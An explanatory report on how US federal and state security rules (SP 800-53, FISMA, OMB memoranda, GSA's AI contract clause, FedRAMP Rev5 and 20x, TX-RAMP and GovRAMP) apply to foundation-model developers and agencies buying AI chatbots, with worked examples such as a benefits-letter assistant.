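# Security requirements for foundation-model developers serving government

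## What a security baseline is and what makes it binding

Foundation models are large AI models, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on them. The developers, the companies that train these models, sell to governments as well as to businesses and the public, and governments have their own security rules. Officials wrote most of those rules for cloud services and defence contractors' networks, and in 2026 the United States added contract terms written for AI. The older rules centre on the security baseline, the minimum set of safeguards that a system must have at a given level of risk. A baseline is binding only when something requires somebody to follow it. In the United States, that requirement can come from a statute, a White House memorandum, a procurement regulation, a contract clause or a certification scheme, and these do not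 all bind the same people.

### A department and its chatbot

In August 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) was preparing to give staff in all its divisions access to OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. Officials first completed a privacy assessment, *OS - HHSCGPT* (2025), in which they rated the system moderate on the government's scale of low, moderate and high. They also listed what staff may not type into it: personal and health information, procurement-sensitive and classified material, pre-decisional drafts, sensitive technical details, nonpublic facts about the workforce, and controlled unclassified information, which is unclassified material that law or policy requires the government to protect. The list covers most of what an office would call internal documents, so an employee cannot, for example, paste in a draft rule to get a summary.

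Another answer on the form may be part of the reason. HHS recorded that the service encrypts conversations, stores them for 30 days and does not share them externally, but "will train the model on personal inputs for optimization." If so, something one employee typed could shape a model that strangers use. Yet under criteria that took effect eleven days earlier, FedRAMP (2025), the federal programme that certifies cloud services, listed OpenAI's business product, ChatGPT Enterprise, as guaranteeing data separation. The HHS form gives the public chatgpt.com address and no product tier, so the two documents may describe different services, or one of them may be wrong. An official deciding whether to lift the ban would have to check the contract and the department's account settings to find out which.

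A ban also depends on people following it, and agencies make exceptions. In January 2026, Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. CISA, which blocks the chatbot by default, said he had permission for short-term, limited use "with DHS controls in place" (Hansen, *CISA Confirms Acting Director Used ChatGPT Under Short Term Exception*). Grassley (2026), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to ask Gottumukkala whether the report was accurate and whether anyone had tried to get OpenAI to remove the documents. If the report was accurate, the documents were by then on a company's computers, where CISA's own safeguards could not protect them.

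### What needs protecting, and from whom

In a purchase like this, both the model and the government's data need protection, as do the systems that hold the data. Protecting the model means protecting its weights (the numbers learned in training, which are enough for anyone who has them to run the model), its training data, and the developer's process for updating it.

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for federal information security divides information security into three properties, which apply to both. Confidentiality means preserving authorised restrictions on access and disclosure, integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction, and availability means timely and reliable access. The table gives examples of how each can fail.

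| Property | Government data and systems | The model |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | An intruder, another customer or the developer's own staff reads an agency's prompts and files | A thief copies the weights and runs the model without the developer's safeguards |
| Integrity | Someone alters stored records, or a model with access to agency systems changes them wrongly | Someone plants false material in the training data or tampers with an update |
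| Availability | Staff cannot reach their files or past conversations | The service fails, or the developer withdraws the version an agency relies on |

The sources of risk also vary. A foreign intelligence service might want both the data and the weights. A developer that trains on customers' inputs puts the data at risk but not the weights, which it already has. An employee in a hurry is mostly a risk to the data. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so the concern is no longer theft of the weights but whether the copy an agency runs is the one the developer published.

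The older rules focus on the government's data. Brian Conrad, a former acting director of FedRAMP, told FedScoop that the program's reviewers look for protections on federal data and do not test whether the software works as intended (*Could a FedRAMP rehaul usher in the US government's AI age?*). A chatbot could therefore pass even if it gave poor answers, or if its developer poorly protected the original weights on a training cluster outside the system under review.

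### Four parties to one service

Up to four organisations share responsibility for this. The developer trains the model and decides when to change it. The cloud host runs the model on its computers, so it holds a working copy of the weights and the agency's traffic. The integrator builds the model into a product and often connects it to the agency's documents. The agency decides who may use the product and what they may put into it.

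One company can fill several of these roles, as Google does by training Gemini and running a cloud. But in spring 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly reached agencies through other firms. FedScoop reported that OpenAI's models were available through Microsoft's government cloud, and Anthropic's through Amazon Web Services and the software company Palantir. Gordon Bitko, of a trade group that represents both developers, told FedScoop that a model provider is best off finding someone else to supply the infrastructure, because there are "hundreds and hundreds of controls that somebody's got to be responsible for." This arrangement saves the developer work, but an official asking who can read stored prompts may need answers from three companies.

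These roles describe what companies do, but their legal duties do not always depend on them. In June 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of much of the government, sought comments on a proposed contract clause for AI (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). The proposal separately defined developers, system operators, integrators and service providers. Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that GSA removed all four definitions from the final version. A subcontractor's duties now depend on whether it handles government data, so a developer whose host keeps all such data away from it may have far fewer duties than one that runs its own service.

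### Controls, baselines and the authorization to operate

A control is a single safeguard that somebody can check, such as multi-factor login. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, maintains the federal catalogue of controls, SP 800-53, which groups them into twenty families, from access control to supply-chain risk. A companion volume, *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), sorts controls into three security baselines, for systems where a failure would have a low, moderate or high impact, and adds a privacy baseline that applies at every level.

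Control SC-28, for example, requires an organisation to protect stored information. The official wording leaves the organisation to specify which information it will protect and whether it will protect confidentiality, integrity or both. Open Security Architecture's *SC-28 Protection of Information at Rest* lists the control in the moderate and high baselines but not the low one. CSF Tools' *SC-28* describes an add-on at the same two levels that requires encryption to prevent unauthorised disclosure and modification.

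For the HHS chatbot, which the department rated moderate, the obvious entry for the second blank in SC-28 is the 30 days of stored conversations. HHS recorded that the service encrypts them. Adding "model weights" to the blank would extend the control to the model, but the wording doesn't require this. Two services can therefore satisfy SC-28 while protecting quite different things, so an official needs to see how the blanks were filled in as well as whether the control is marked as met.

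NIST calls the baselines a starting point and expects organisations to tailor them by adding, removing or adjusting controls to suit their mission and the threats they face. It published the baselines in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared, and left them unchanged when it updated the catalogue in August 2025. Their age is a limited drawback, since stored text needs protecting whether a person or a model wrote it. But an agency that wants safeguards against tampering with a model update, for example, has to work out for itself which general controls apply.

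After the controls are in place and tested, a senior federal official must authorize the system to run and explicitly accept the remaining risk to the agency, individuals, other organisations and the nation, on the basis of an agreed set of controls. NIST's glossary lists this decision as a *security authorization to operate*, with a definition taken from Circular A-130, a standing instruction from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. The person who makes it is the authorizing official, whom NIST defines as someone with the authority to assume responsibility for the system.

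So an authorization is a judgement about acceptable risk, not a guarantee of safety, and a developer cannot issue one to itself. Two agencies can reach different decisions from the same evidence if, for example, one plans to put press releases into the chatbot and the other medical files. HHS appears to have recorded on its form that ChatGPT had no authorization yet, with 29 August 2025 as the actual or planned date.

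### How a voluntary standard becomes a duty

A standard is a technical description of good practice, and guidance is advice on how to follow it. Neither binds anyone by itself. A statute is a law passed by Congress, and a contract term is a promise a company makes to a customer. The same document can be optional for one organization and binding on another. For example, a bank may follow SP 800-53 voluntarily, a federal agency must use it, and a supplier may have promised in a contract to use it.

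| Route | Whom it binds | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Agency heads | OMB and the Secretary of Homeland Security; inspectors general evaluate and Congress receives reports |
| OMB circular or memorandum | Agencies | OMB |
| Procurement regulation | Contracting officers | The agency's procurement leadership |
| Contract clause | The prime contractor, and subcontractors to whom it passes the duty | The contracting officer; the prime contractor against its subcontractors |
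| Certification | Companies that want the certificate | The certifying body, by refusing or withdrawing it |

In title 15 of the U.S. Code, Congress told NIST to develop standards and minimum requirements for systems that an agency uses or that a contractor runs for it. In title 40, Congress made the minimum security standards "compulsory and binding", though the President may disapprove or modify them. Under the *Federal agency responsibilities* section of the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA), the head of each agency must protect information and systems in proportion to the harm a breach would do, follow the binding standards and OMB's policies, and have the agency test its controls at least once a year. Systems for intelligence, weapons and military command follow separate rules.

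The agency head's duty extends to systems that contractors operate and information that others maintain on the agency's behalf. How far this duty applies to a commercial chatbot is debatable. HHS answered no on the form when asked whether ChatGPT was a FISMA-reportable system. That is understandable, since OpenAI runs ChatGPT for everybody rather than specifically for HHS. But a month of stored staff conversations looks much like information that a company maintains for an agency.

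FISMA's enforcement powers apply only to agencies. The OMB director can hold an agency to account, including through its budget, and the Secretary of Homeland Security can issue binding operational directives, which are compulsory orders to agencies about a known or suspected threat. The act sets no fines for developers. It affects them indirectly, when an agency that must answer for its systems demands evidence or declines to sign.

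**OMB instructions.** OMB uses circulars for instructions it expects to last two years or more, according to the *Handbook Other IT Authorities* on CIO.gov, while its memoranda can change faster. The Biden administration had required agencies to obtain a signed form from software producers, attesting to secure development practices, before using certain products. On 23 January 2026, OMB's director ended that requirement in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), calling the process "unproven and burdensome". He left each agency head responsible for the security of whatever runs on the agency's network, and told agencies to set assurance requirements that match their own risks. Agencies may still ask for the old form, and their contracts may require producers to supply a list of their software's components on request.

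OMB rescinded only the government-wide duty to collect attestations; NIST's secure-development standard remained in place. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) describes the memorandum as a move from uniform security requirements to ones that each agency tailors. A developer with a dozen federal customers could therefore have less paperwork, or different paperwork for each agency.

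**Regulation and contract.** Procurement regulations tell contracting officers, the officials who sign for the government, which clauses to use. The company is bound once the clause is in its contract. Of the five routes, only this one gives an official direct power over the company. NIST wrote SP 800-171, its requirements for controlled unclassified information on non-federal systems, for agencies to put into contracts, and the Defense Department checks contractors' networks through a scheme called CMMC. GSA issued its AI clause as a class deviation, an authorised departure from its published procurement rules that contracting officers can use without waiting for formal rulemaking. The deviation takes effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the prime contractor is responsible for carrying out the clause and that the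 government may suspend use of the model at any time.

No statute requires a developer to seek FedRAMP certification. The pressure is commercial, because agencies can reuse the certification finding instead of each starting from scratch. One trade-group director described certification to FedScoop as "a license to participate". An uncertified developer can still sell through a certified host. In either case, an official at each agency must still sign the authorization to operate.

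## Working out which requirements apply

A developer that wants to sell to government has to establish who the buyer is, what data the model will process, how it will deliver the model, and which controls it must run itself. It makes sense to take these in order. The buyer determines which rules apply, the data mostly determines how strict they are, and the delivery route determines how much of the work falls to the developer.

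### The buyer

A federal civilian agency will expect SP 800-53 controls and, for most cloud services, FedRAMP certification. Defence buyers also apply their own grades for cloud services, called impact levels, and require CMMC checks on the contractor's network. States and foreign governments have their own schemes.

Two civilian agencies can still ask for different things. An OMB memorandum that FedRAMP reproduces on its site requires agencies to obtain and maintain a FedRAMP authorization for any cloud service within the programme's scope. Yet the Department of Veterans Affairs' *FedRAMP and Cloud Procurement Clarification* (2026), from its deputy chief information officer, tells staff not to state or imply in a solicitation that a bidder must already be certified to compete or win. The winning bidder must still meet SP 800-53 and obtain the department's authorization to operate before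 the service goes live. The bidder should have a security assessment report, architecture and data-flow diagrams, an asset inventory and vulnerability scans ready to hand over.

The department also promised to keep complying with OMB's memoranda. An uncertified developer can therefore bid, but it should ask whether the department expects certification later and, if so, by when.

### The data

Agencies rate their data under FIPS 199, a mandatory federal standard that covers everything except classified information and national security systems. NIST's *Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199, Standards for Security Categorization* (2004) explains the method. For each type of information, officials estimate the harm from a loss of confidentiality, of integrity and of availability, and rate each one separately:

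- Low means a limited effect. The agency can still do its main work, though noticeably less well, and any harm to people is minor.
- Moderate means a serious effect. The agency works much less effectively, or people suffer significant harm short of death or life-threatening injury.
- High means a severe or catastrophic effect. The agency cannot perform one of its main functions, or people may die.

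Suppose a benefits agency wants an assistant that drafts letters telling claimants what they will receive and why. The assistant reads the agency's published rules and claimants' files, which contain incomes and medical details.

| Information | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants' files and draft letters | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Published rules and letter templates | Low | Moderate | Low |
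| The system as a whole | Moderate | Moderate | Low |

A leak could seriously embarrass claimants or expose them to fraud. An altered payment or deadline could cost somebody a month's rent. If the assistant fails for a day, staff can write the letters themselves. The system takes the highest rating in each column, and the highest of those three sets its overall level. The SP 800-53 control *RA-2 Security Categorization* calls this the high-water mark. The letter assistant is therefore a moderate system, so the agency starts from the moderate baseline. The low availability rating doesn't reduce the level, but it gives the agency a reason to choose lighter backup arrangements when it tailors the controls.

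A single high rating would make the whole system high. This would happen if some files held the addresses of people hiding from violent relatives, because a leak could get someone killed. The agency would then need a service certified at that level, or would have to keep those files out of the assistant. NIST points out that passwords and encryption keys also need the same protection as the most sensitive user information on the system.

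Controlled unclassified information needs a separate check because its status does not depend on an official's estimate of harm. The National Archives keeps the register of categories, which include health, tax and procurement information. The governing regulation, 32 CFR 2002.14, incorporates NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199, 2004) and sets moderate as the minimum confidentiality rating for the basic kind of controlled information. Some categories, such as tax returns, have further rules.

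Which requirements apply also depends on where this information is held. SP 800-53 usually governs a system that a company runs on an agency's behalf, while a contract can apply SP 800-171 to the company's own network. If one of the developer's engineers copies a claimant's file from the service to an office laptop, perhaps to investigate a bad answer, SP 800-171 may then apply.

Once the agency knows the data, it can decide whether FedRAMP applies. FedRAMP leaves that decision to the agency and tells it to look at the particular use, since one product can be in scope for one office and out of scope for another. The agency should ask whether:

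- the service will handle sensitive federal information that the agency has a duty to oversee;
- the agency will need its own configured tenant (a separate customer area) or other central administration;
- the service will connect to the agency's security systems, such as single sign-on;
- other agencies could reasonably be expected to use it.

A use is in scope if the answer to all four questions is yes, and out of scope if every answer is no. FedRAMP says of mixed answers that "it's complicated" and gives examples to help. Staff who put only public or non-sensitive information into a public chatbot are using it much like a search engine, which is exempt. This may be another reason to list forbidden inputs, as HHS does. The letter assistant, bought as a hosted product, would probably get four yeses.

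### The delivery route

An inherited control is one that another organisation runs and a system's owner can rely on, such as the guards and locks at a cloud host's data centre. A developer that inherits more controls has less to build and prove, but also less say over when customers get a new model.

| Route | Inherited controls | What stays with the developer | Speed and access to new models |
|---|---|---|---|
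| Developer's own service | Data-centre security, if a certified host supplies it | Most of the rest, including staff access, logging and patching | Slow to certify; new models can then follow quickly |
| Certified government cloud | Data centres, networks, encryption and the host's logging | Faults in the model, and any customer data the developer receives | No separate service to certify; delays vary by host and model |
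| Integrator's product | The cloud host's controls and the integrator's | Faults in the model, and answers to the integrator's security questions | The integrator decides when to adopt a new model |
| Open weights run by the agency | The agency's cloud or data-centre controls | Publishing authentic weights and warning of known faults | Ready on release, but the agency must secure it; closed models are unavailable |

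A developer pays the most upfront if it runs its own service. FedScoop reported in spring 2025 that FedRAMP authorization could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, sometimes millions, and that OpenAI was already pursuing a moderate authorization. FedRAMP added ChatGPT to its list of prioritised AI services that September. Nearly eight months later, in April, OpenAI (2026) announced the authorization for ChatGPT Enterprise and for the API (the interface through which other software calls its models).

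Having its own certified service gave OpenAI control over when agencies got new models, so it could offer them GPT-5.5 straight away. That same month, Microsoft's government cloud still listed GPT-5.1, a model from the previous November, as new. Microsoft has since expanded its government range, so the gap may have changed.

The certified version also offers less than the commercial one. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* lists the company's flagship models but no image, speech or life-science models. In the certified version, ChatGPT on the web has only its chat mode and searches stored copies of web pages instead of the live web. An agency that moves from a commercial workspace can bring its conversations but not their attached files.

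A certified government cloud spares the developer much of this, but the wait for new models varies. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached Bedrock, the model service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), in September 2025 and GovCloud, the AWS regions for government and regulated customers, in November (AWSInsider, *AWS Expands Reach of Latest Claude Sonnet 'Most Intelligent' AI Model*, 2025). Usage limits in GovCloud stayed low until February, when AWS raised them 25-fold to match its commercial regions (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock increases default quotas for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 model*, 2026). By contrast, AWS offered Claude Fable 5.1 in GovCloud on 1 September (AWS, 2026), a day after Anthropic had designated it a model needing extra safeguards.

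A cloud's certification may not cover every model available in it. AWS publishes the approval status of each model, and in a May 2026 version of its *Amazon Bedrock models* the newest Anthropic entries were from the Claude 4.5 family. AWS listed moderate approval in its ordinary US regions separately from high approval in GovCloud, and not every model had both. An official should check the current list for the exact model and region. The agency may also have to do some of the security work itself. For example, Microsoft turns off part of its abuse monitoring in Azure Government and makes the customer responsible for it.

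An integrator adds another layer between the developer and the agency. For the letter assistant, the integrator would connect the tool to the claims database and limit each caseworker to the files they were allowed to see, which the developer couldn't do from outside. In November 2026, FedRAMP began listing in its public Marketplace the outside resources each product relies on, whether each resource is certified, and how the product uses it. An official can check this list before asking the integrator about the model.

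An agency that runs an open-weight model itself sends the developer no prompts. FedRAMP excludes systems that serve a single agency on cloud infrastructure, as well as independent software installed in an agency's own part of a cloud. The cloud host remains in scope, and the agency must still apply SP 800-53 and authorize the system. If the agency later offers the assistant to other agencies, and each has to manage its own part, FedRAMP may apply. FedRAMP gives the example of a cloud platform at the Department of Agriculture that is in scope because its customers share responsibility for security.

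Agencies can also use open-weight models without running their own servers. AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announces FedRAMP High approval in GovCloud for open-weight models from OpenAI and NVIDIA. Under this arrangement, a host again handles the prompts and provides controls.

### The boundary and who owns each control

The authorization boundary encloses everything an official is asked to authorize. Older draft guidance from FedRAMP quotes NIST's definition, which covers all components of the system except separately authorized systems connected to it. FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) sets the current test for cloud providers, which must include every resource likely to handle federal customer data or to affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. Metadata (data about data, such as file names and times of use)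 counts when it meets the same test. For each outside resource within scope, the provider must explain why it uses the resource and how it limits the risk to federal data. The rule already applies to new certifications on FedRAMP's newer 20x track and starts to apply to the rest in January 2027.

The word "likely" leaves room for argument. A computing cluster that trains a developer's next model may never handle federal data, but if engineers can send an update from it directly into the government service, an assessor could reasonably decide that the cluster affects the integrity of the data there. Requiring a separate approval step before each release would strengthen the developer's case for leaving the cluster out.

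For each control inside the boundary, the parties need to write down who runs it, and often more than one of them does. In the letter assistant, for example, encryption of stored data may be split between the cloud host, which encrypts its disks, and the integrator, which encrypts a searchable copy of claimants' files. The integrator can provide multi-factor login, but the agency has to switch it on and close the accounts of people who leave. If the parties record either control only as "inherited", the official can't tell whether anyone has done the part that isn't inherited.

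### State buyers

State and local governments can use GovRAMP, a non-profit scheme formerly called StateRAMP, which verifies cloud services against standards based on NIST's. Texas has a compulsory programme, TX-RAMP. Under the Texas Administrative Code, a state agency must confirm that a cloud service holding its data is certified before it signs or renews a contract. Low-impact services need Level 1 certification, and moderate- or high-impact ones need Level 2.

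The Texas Administrative Code's *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Responsibilities and Mandatory Standards* requires Texas to accept FedRAMP or StateRAMP authorization once it receives the evidence. The levels must match. FedRAMP Low satisfies TX-RAMP Level 1, and Moderate or High satisfies Level 2, according to Knox Systems' *What Is TX-RAMP?* (2026). GovRAMP warns that Texas does not accept LI-SaaS, a lighter FedRAMP category for low-impact software. Vendors have to request recognition because Texas ended automatic listing in October 2024. Knox advises getting federal certification first, which fits the rules, although Knox sells help with that certification. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists the FedRAMP versions of ChatGPT and its API at TX-RAMP Level 2.

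Elsewhere, federal certification reduces a vendor's work but isn't enough by itself. Under GovRAMP's *Fast Track Program*, a vendor can reuse its federal security documents, but GovRAMP still reviews them and charges its normal fee. The vendor also needs either a sponsor or approval from a committee of five government officials. The sponsor must be an eligible official from a state, local, tribal or territorial government or a public university, not a federal agency. In July 2026, GovRAMP reported that FedRAMP accepts GovRAMP only towards Class A, the lowest of FedRAMP's main certification classes.

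### Common scoping errors

Logs are easy to overlook when working out which requirements apply, because people think of them as technical records. A model's logs may contain whole prompts and answers, including a claimant's medical history, and the developer may want to keep them to look for misuse. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), customers who wanted Claude Fable 5 through Bedrock in June had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days, with human review. Data from earlier models had stayed within AWS's boundary. AWS also recorded changes to the new data-sharing setting under a different event source, so a customer's existing alarms could miss them.

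AWS withdrew Fable 5 three days later, at Anthropic's request, because of a government export-control directive, and the data arrangement later changed. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS stores retained prompts and outputs itself and does not share them with model providers. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still sets a default minimum retention period of 30 days for the company's most capable models on every cloud, with temporary exemptions for eligible customers. AWS plans to end those exemptions on 31 December 2026, so an exempt customer's data-flow diagram may no longer be accurate in January. An official should ask where the logs for the chosen model and region go, who can read them and when the terms expire.

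Customer support creates a similar gap. AWS warns that some metadata about custom models may leave GovCloud when a customer asks it to investigate a problem. OpenAI tells customers to leave sensitive content out of reports about failed requests. A caseworker who pastes a claimant's letter into a support ticket may have sent it outside the certified service. If support engineers can open stored prompts directly, their accounts and tools belong in the assessment.

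Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on examples chosen for a task, leaves several copies of data to track. An agency might supply 5,000 old benefits letters. The originals, the cleaned copies and any test set all contain claimants' details, and the tuned model may reproduce some of those details. A careful assessor would give the copies, the test set and the new weights the same confidentiality rating as the original letters. Deleting the uploaded file at the end of the job would not remove the other copies or the weights.

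Developers and agencies also wrongly assume that a certification covers everything under a product's name. FedRAMP excludes software that a provider supplies separately for installation on agency systems, which typically includes phone and desktop apps that the provider doesn't fully manage. An agency may therefore have to do its own assessment of an app even though the service behind it is certified. OpenAI's certified API has a separate government address, and the certification doesn't cover use through an ordinary commercial account and address. Scope can also change after approval. FedRAMP treats a coding assistant as out of scope while it works only on public code, but the assistant comes into scope when a team starts using it on a restricted repository.

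## Getting a hosted model certified under FedRAMP

A developer whose hosted service falls within FedRAMP's scope can choose between two kinds of certification. FedRAMP is retiring the older kind, Rev5, which is named after the fifth revision of SP 800-53. Under the newer kind, 20x, the developer replaces most of the long security documents with automated checks and keeps them running while it holds the certification.

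### Why the older process was slow

Under Rev5, a company normally needs a federal agency to authorize its service and then sponsor it for certification. Reviewers manually check documents describing how the company meets each control. FedRAMP (2025) reviewed its own record and described a programme in crisis in late 2024. Final authorization took more than a year and sometimes nearly two. Almost 90 services were waiting, and FedRAMP planned to complete only 50 that year. A newcomer could expect the whole process to take two to three years, if it found a sponsor. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a trade group, complained that many agencies struggled to afford even one new sponsorship a year and that several sponsored none of the services they used.

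Certified companies had to wait again whenever they made a significant change, because agency security teams had to approve it in advance. The Business Software Alliance, another trade group, put that wait at 4 to 12 months. A company that updates its commercial product every week can't pause updates for that long, but it can keep a separate copy for government and update it less often. FedRAMP acknowledged that its requirements had effectively forced companies to do this, and that the government versions were worse and cost more. Nearly every service it authorized in the 2023 and 2024 fiscal years was a separate government version. With AI models, a wait that long could mean agencies get a model after its successor has come out.

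Long documents were only one cause of the delays. In fiscal year 2025, FedRAMP moved nearly all its staff onto the backlog. Its final reviewers also stopped trying to eliminate every risk and focused on whether agencies had the information they needed. Final review times fell below 30 days, and FedRAMP completed 131 Rev5 authorizations that year, compared with a little over 350 in the previous 13 years. The Rev5 process had therefore sped up considerably before 20x opened to everyone, but companies still needed a sponsor.

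### What changed under 20x

A 20x applicant deals directly with FedRAMP and needs no sponsor. It shows that its service meets the Key Security Indicators, short statements of security outcomes that are each linked to related SP 800-53 controls. One indicator in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) is that a company persistently reviews whether its security training is effective, including training for engineers and incident responders. A company might have described its training programme in a few paragraphs under Rev5, whereas under 20x its software might compare training records with the staff list every night and alert a manager when an engineer's course has lapsed.

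Automated checks suit some safeguards better than others. Software can confirm every hour that encryption is switched on for stored conversations, but it can't easily judge whether an engineer had a good reason to read one. The company also designs its own checks, so an outside assessor still has to examine whether they measure the right things.

FedRAMP is also replacing advance approval of changes with notification to customers. In a 2024 memorandum, OMB had told it to let providers make changes "at their own pace". This should make it easier to sell agencies the ordinary commercial product, and FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Type* discourages separate government versions. Some remain, however, such as OpenAI's certified ChatGPT, which has its own address and fewer features than the commercial version.

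Developers that run models in their own data centres can't use 20x yet, because FedRAMP designed it for services that run on an already certified cloud. They must use Rev5 for now. FedRAMP plans to add 20x rules for them in 2027, in a stage called Phase 4. But it will stop taking Rev5 applications on 11 June 2027, and Lazarus Alliance's *FedRAMP 20x Phase 4 Is Open* (2026) reports that Phase 4 will last until at least the end of that month. A developer that misses the Rev5 deadline could therefore find neither route open for a while.

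### The 2026 rules and their deadlines

On 24 June 2026, FedRAMP released its Consolidated Rules for 2026, which cover both kinds of certification (FedRAMP, 2026). The rules become mandatory for everyone on 1 January 2027, although some parts apply earlier or allow extra time (FedRAMP, *Important Dates for the Consolidated Rules for 2026*).

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 4 July 2026 | New 20x applicants must follow the rules; current certificate holders may adopt them early |
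| 31 August 2026 | FedRAMP opens applications for 20x Classes B and C |
| 7 December 2026 | Rules on finding and reporting vulnerabilities take effect for 20x services, with a grace period until 7 March 2027 |
| 1 January 2027 | The rules become mandatory for everyone |
| 11 June 2027 | FedRAMP stops accepting new Rev5 applications |
| 31 December 2028 | Existing Rev5 certifications last until at least this date |

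A company that already holds a 20x certification has until its first independent assessment begun after 1 January 2027 to comply with several parts of the rules. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* says that existing Rev5 certifications will remain active until at least the last date in the table, unless somebody directs FedRAMP otherwise. Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change* describes that date as their planned end, which is firmer than FedRAMP's own wording.

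### Classes A to D

FedRAMP used to label services low, moderate or high, the FIPS 199 levels that agencies use for their own systems. It now grades certifications from Class A to Class D.

| Class | Older label it resembles | What FedRAMP presumes it is adequate for |
|---|---|---|
| A | FedRAMP Ready, a preliminary status | Pilots, testing, and very low-risk uses such as handling public information |
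| B | Low | Most low-impact systems, and some moderate or high ones with extra safeguards |
| C | Moderate | Most low- and moderate-impact systems, and some high ones with extra safeguards |
| D | High | Most unclassified systems at any level |

FedRAMP's classes correspond only loosely to its impact levels. In July, FedRAMP (2026) announced that Class C "replaces the FedRAMP Moderate impact level", but in its guidance it tells agencies not to treat the classes as one-for-one replacements. A class measures how much evidence the provider has promised to supply, and how often. According to FedRAMP, many companies with excellent security choose Class A or B because the evidence for a higher class costs money and would raise the price of their service. An official comparing a Class B chatbot with a Class C one therefore can't assume that the second is more secure, only that its provider has promised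 more evidence.

The letter assistant from the benefits agency example is a moderate system, so the agency would normally look for Class C. It could accept Class B if it added its own safeguards, such as removing claimants' names and medical details before the text reached the model.

FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Class* recommends that most newcomers start with Class A. A company can apply with a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an outside auditor examines how the company's controls worked over a period. Once it has a federal customer, it has 12 months to begin moving to a higher class. FedRAMP warns companies against going straight to Class C unless they already have a government contract that requires it.

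### Class C step by step

Suppose a developer sells a chatbot that runs on a certified cloud, and an agency customer has asked for Class C. The rules from FedRAMP (2026) would take it through roughly these steps:

1. The developer chooses 20x Class C as its target and gets the chatbot listed in the FedRAMP Marketplace, the programme's public catalogue. It must do this before applying. The listing rules cover agency use cases and continued progress towards certification.
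2. It works out which systems are in scope. For a chatbot, these would usually include the servers running the model, the stored conversations, the staff accounts that can open them and the tools that release updates.
3. It builds at least two automated methods to check each Key Security Indicator. For the training indicator, the nightly comparison of records could be one method. Another could track how many engineers report simulated phishing emails.
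4. It assembles a certification package, containing an overview of the service, a record of how it meets and checks each requirement, and a real or sample copy of the report it will later send customers. Much of this has to be in a format that software can read, so that agencies can load it into their own tools.
5. It hires an assessor that FedRAMP recognises. In the words of FedRAMP's *Phase 2 Pilot Assessment*, the assessor's purpose is to "analyze and validate the information" that the provider presents. The assessor also attests to the quality of the material, which FedRAMP then uses to judge the service.
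6. It verifies that the package is current and applies within seven days. A consultant may help prepare the application but can't submit it, and the developer is responsible for any mistakes the consultant makes.

The assessment must be no more than three months old when the developer applies. If the assessor finished on 1 February 2027, the developer could use the assessment unchanged until 1 May. After that, the assessor would have to review everything that had changed, and from November the developer would need a new assessment. A developer that frequently releases models has a good reason to apply promptly, because the assessor would have more changes to review.

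FedRAMP aims to certify qualified services within 30 days of receiving their packages. Those 30 days don't include the time a developer needs to build the checks and complete the assessment.

### After certification

FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026) requires a certified developer to publish information about its service in both human-readable and machine-readable formats. This information includes a description of the service, a detailed list of its components and their security categories, instructions for configuring it securely, a security contact, the name of the current assessor and the date of the next report. An official can use the list of components to check whether a particular feature, such as file uploads, is part of the certified service.

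The developer puts more sensitive evidence in a trust center, a website where it controls access. If the developer refuses an agency's request to see the evidence, it must tell FedRAMP within five business days.

Every three months, the developer also reports what has changed, what it plans to change in at least the next three months, which vulnerabilities it has decided to accept, and any reportable security incidents. The report names every agency that uses the product directly. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) notes that the new rules formalise the duty to notify customers of significant changes. Replacing a chatbot's main model would likely require such a notice, since the new model might respond quite differently to the same prompt. However, a notice gives an agency less power than the old approval process did. An agency that objects to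 the new model can restrict how staff use the service or stop using it, but it can't make the developer delay the change.

The automated checks continue throughout. FedRAMP recommends that even Class A providers check their machines and software at least once a month. It also treats an out-of-date entry in the security record as a vulnerability that the provider must detect and fix. For example, if a developer has recorded that it deletes conversations after 30 days and its engineers extend the period to 90, the old entry counts as a vulnerability. A provider that fails to keep up these duties can lose its certification.

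### The AI fast lane and the first certifications

In August 2025, before the new rules existed, FedRAMP began giving priority to conversational AI services for routine use by federal workers. To qualify, a service had to meet all five of these criteria from FedRAMP:

- It offers business features such as single sign-on, access based on a person's role, and real-time analytics.
- It guarantees to keep customers' data separate, so that nothing a model learns from training on an agency's data leaves the agency's environment without permission.
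- At least five of the large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act want it, or the council of federal chief information officers specifically recommends it.
- Agencies can buy it through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a set of standing government-wide contracts.
- It can meet the requirements for 20x authorization within two months of its acceptance for priority.

The demand and schedule criteria favour companies that already do business with government. A small developer that protects data just as well could fail to qualify because five large agencies don't know of it.

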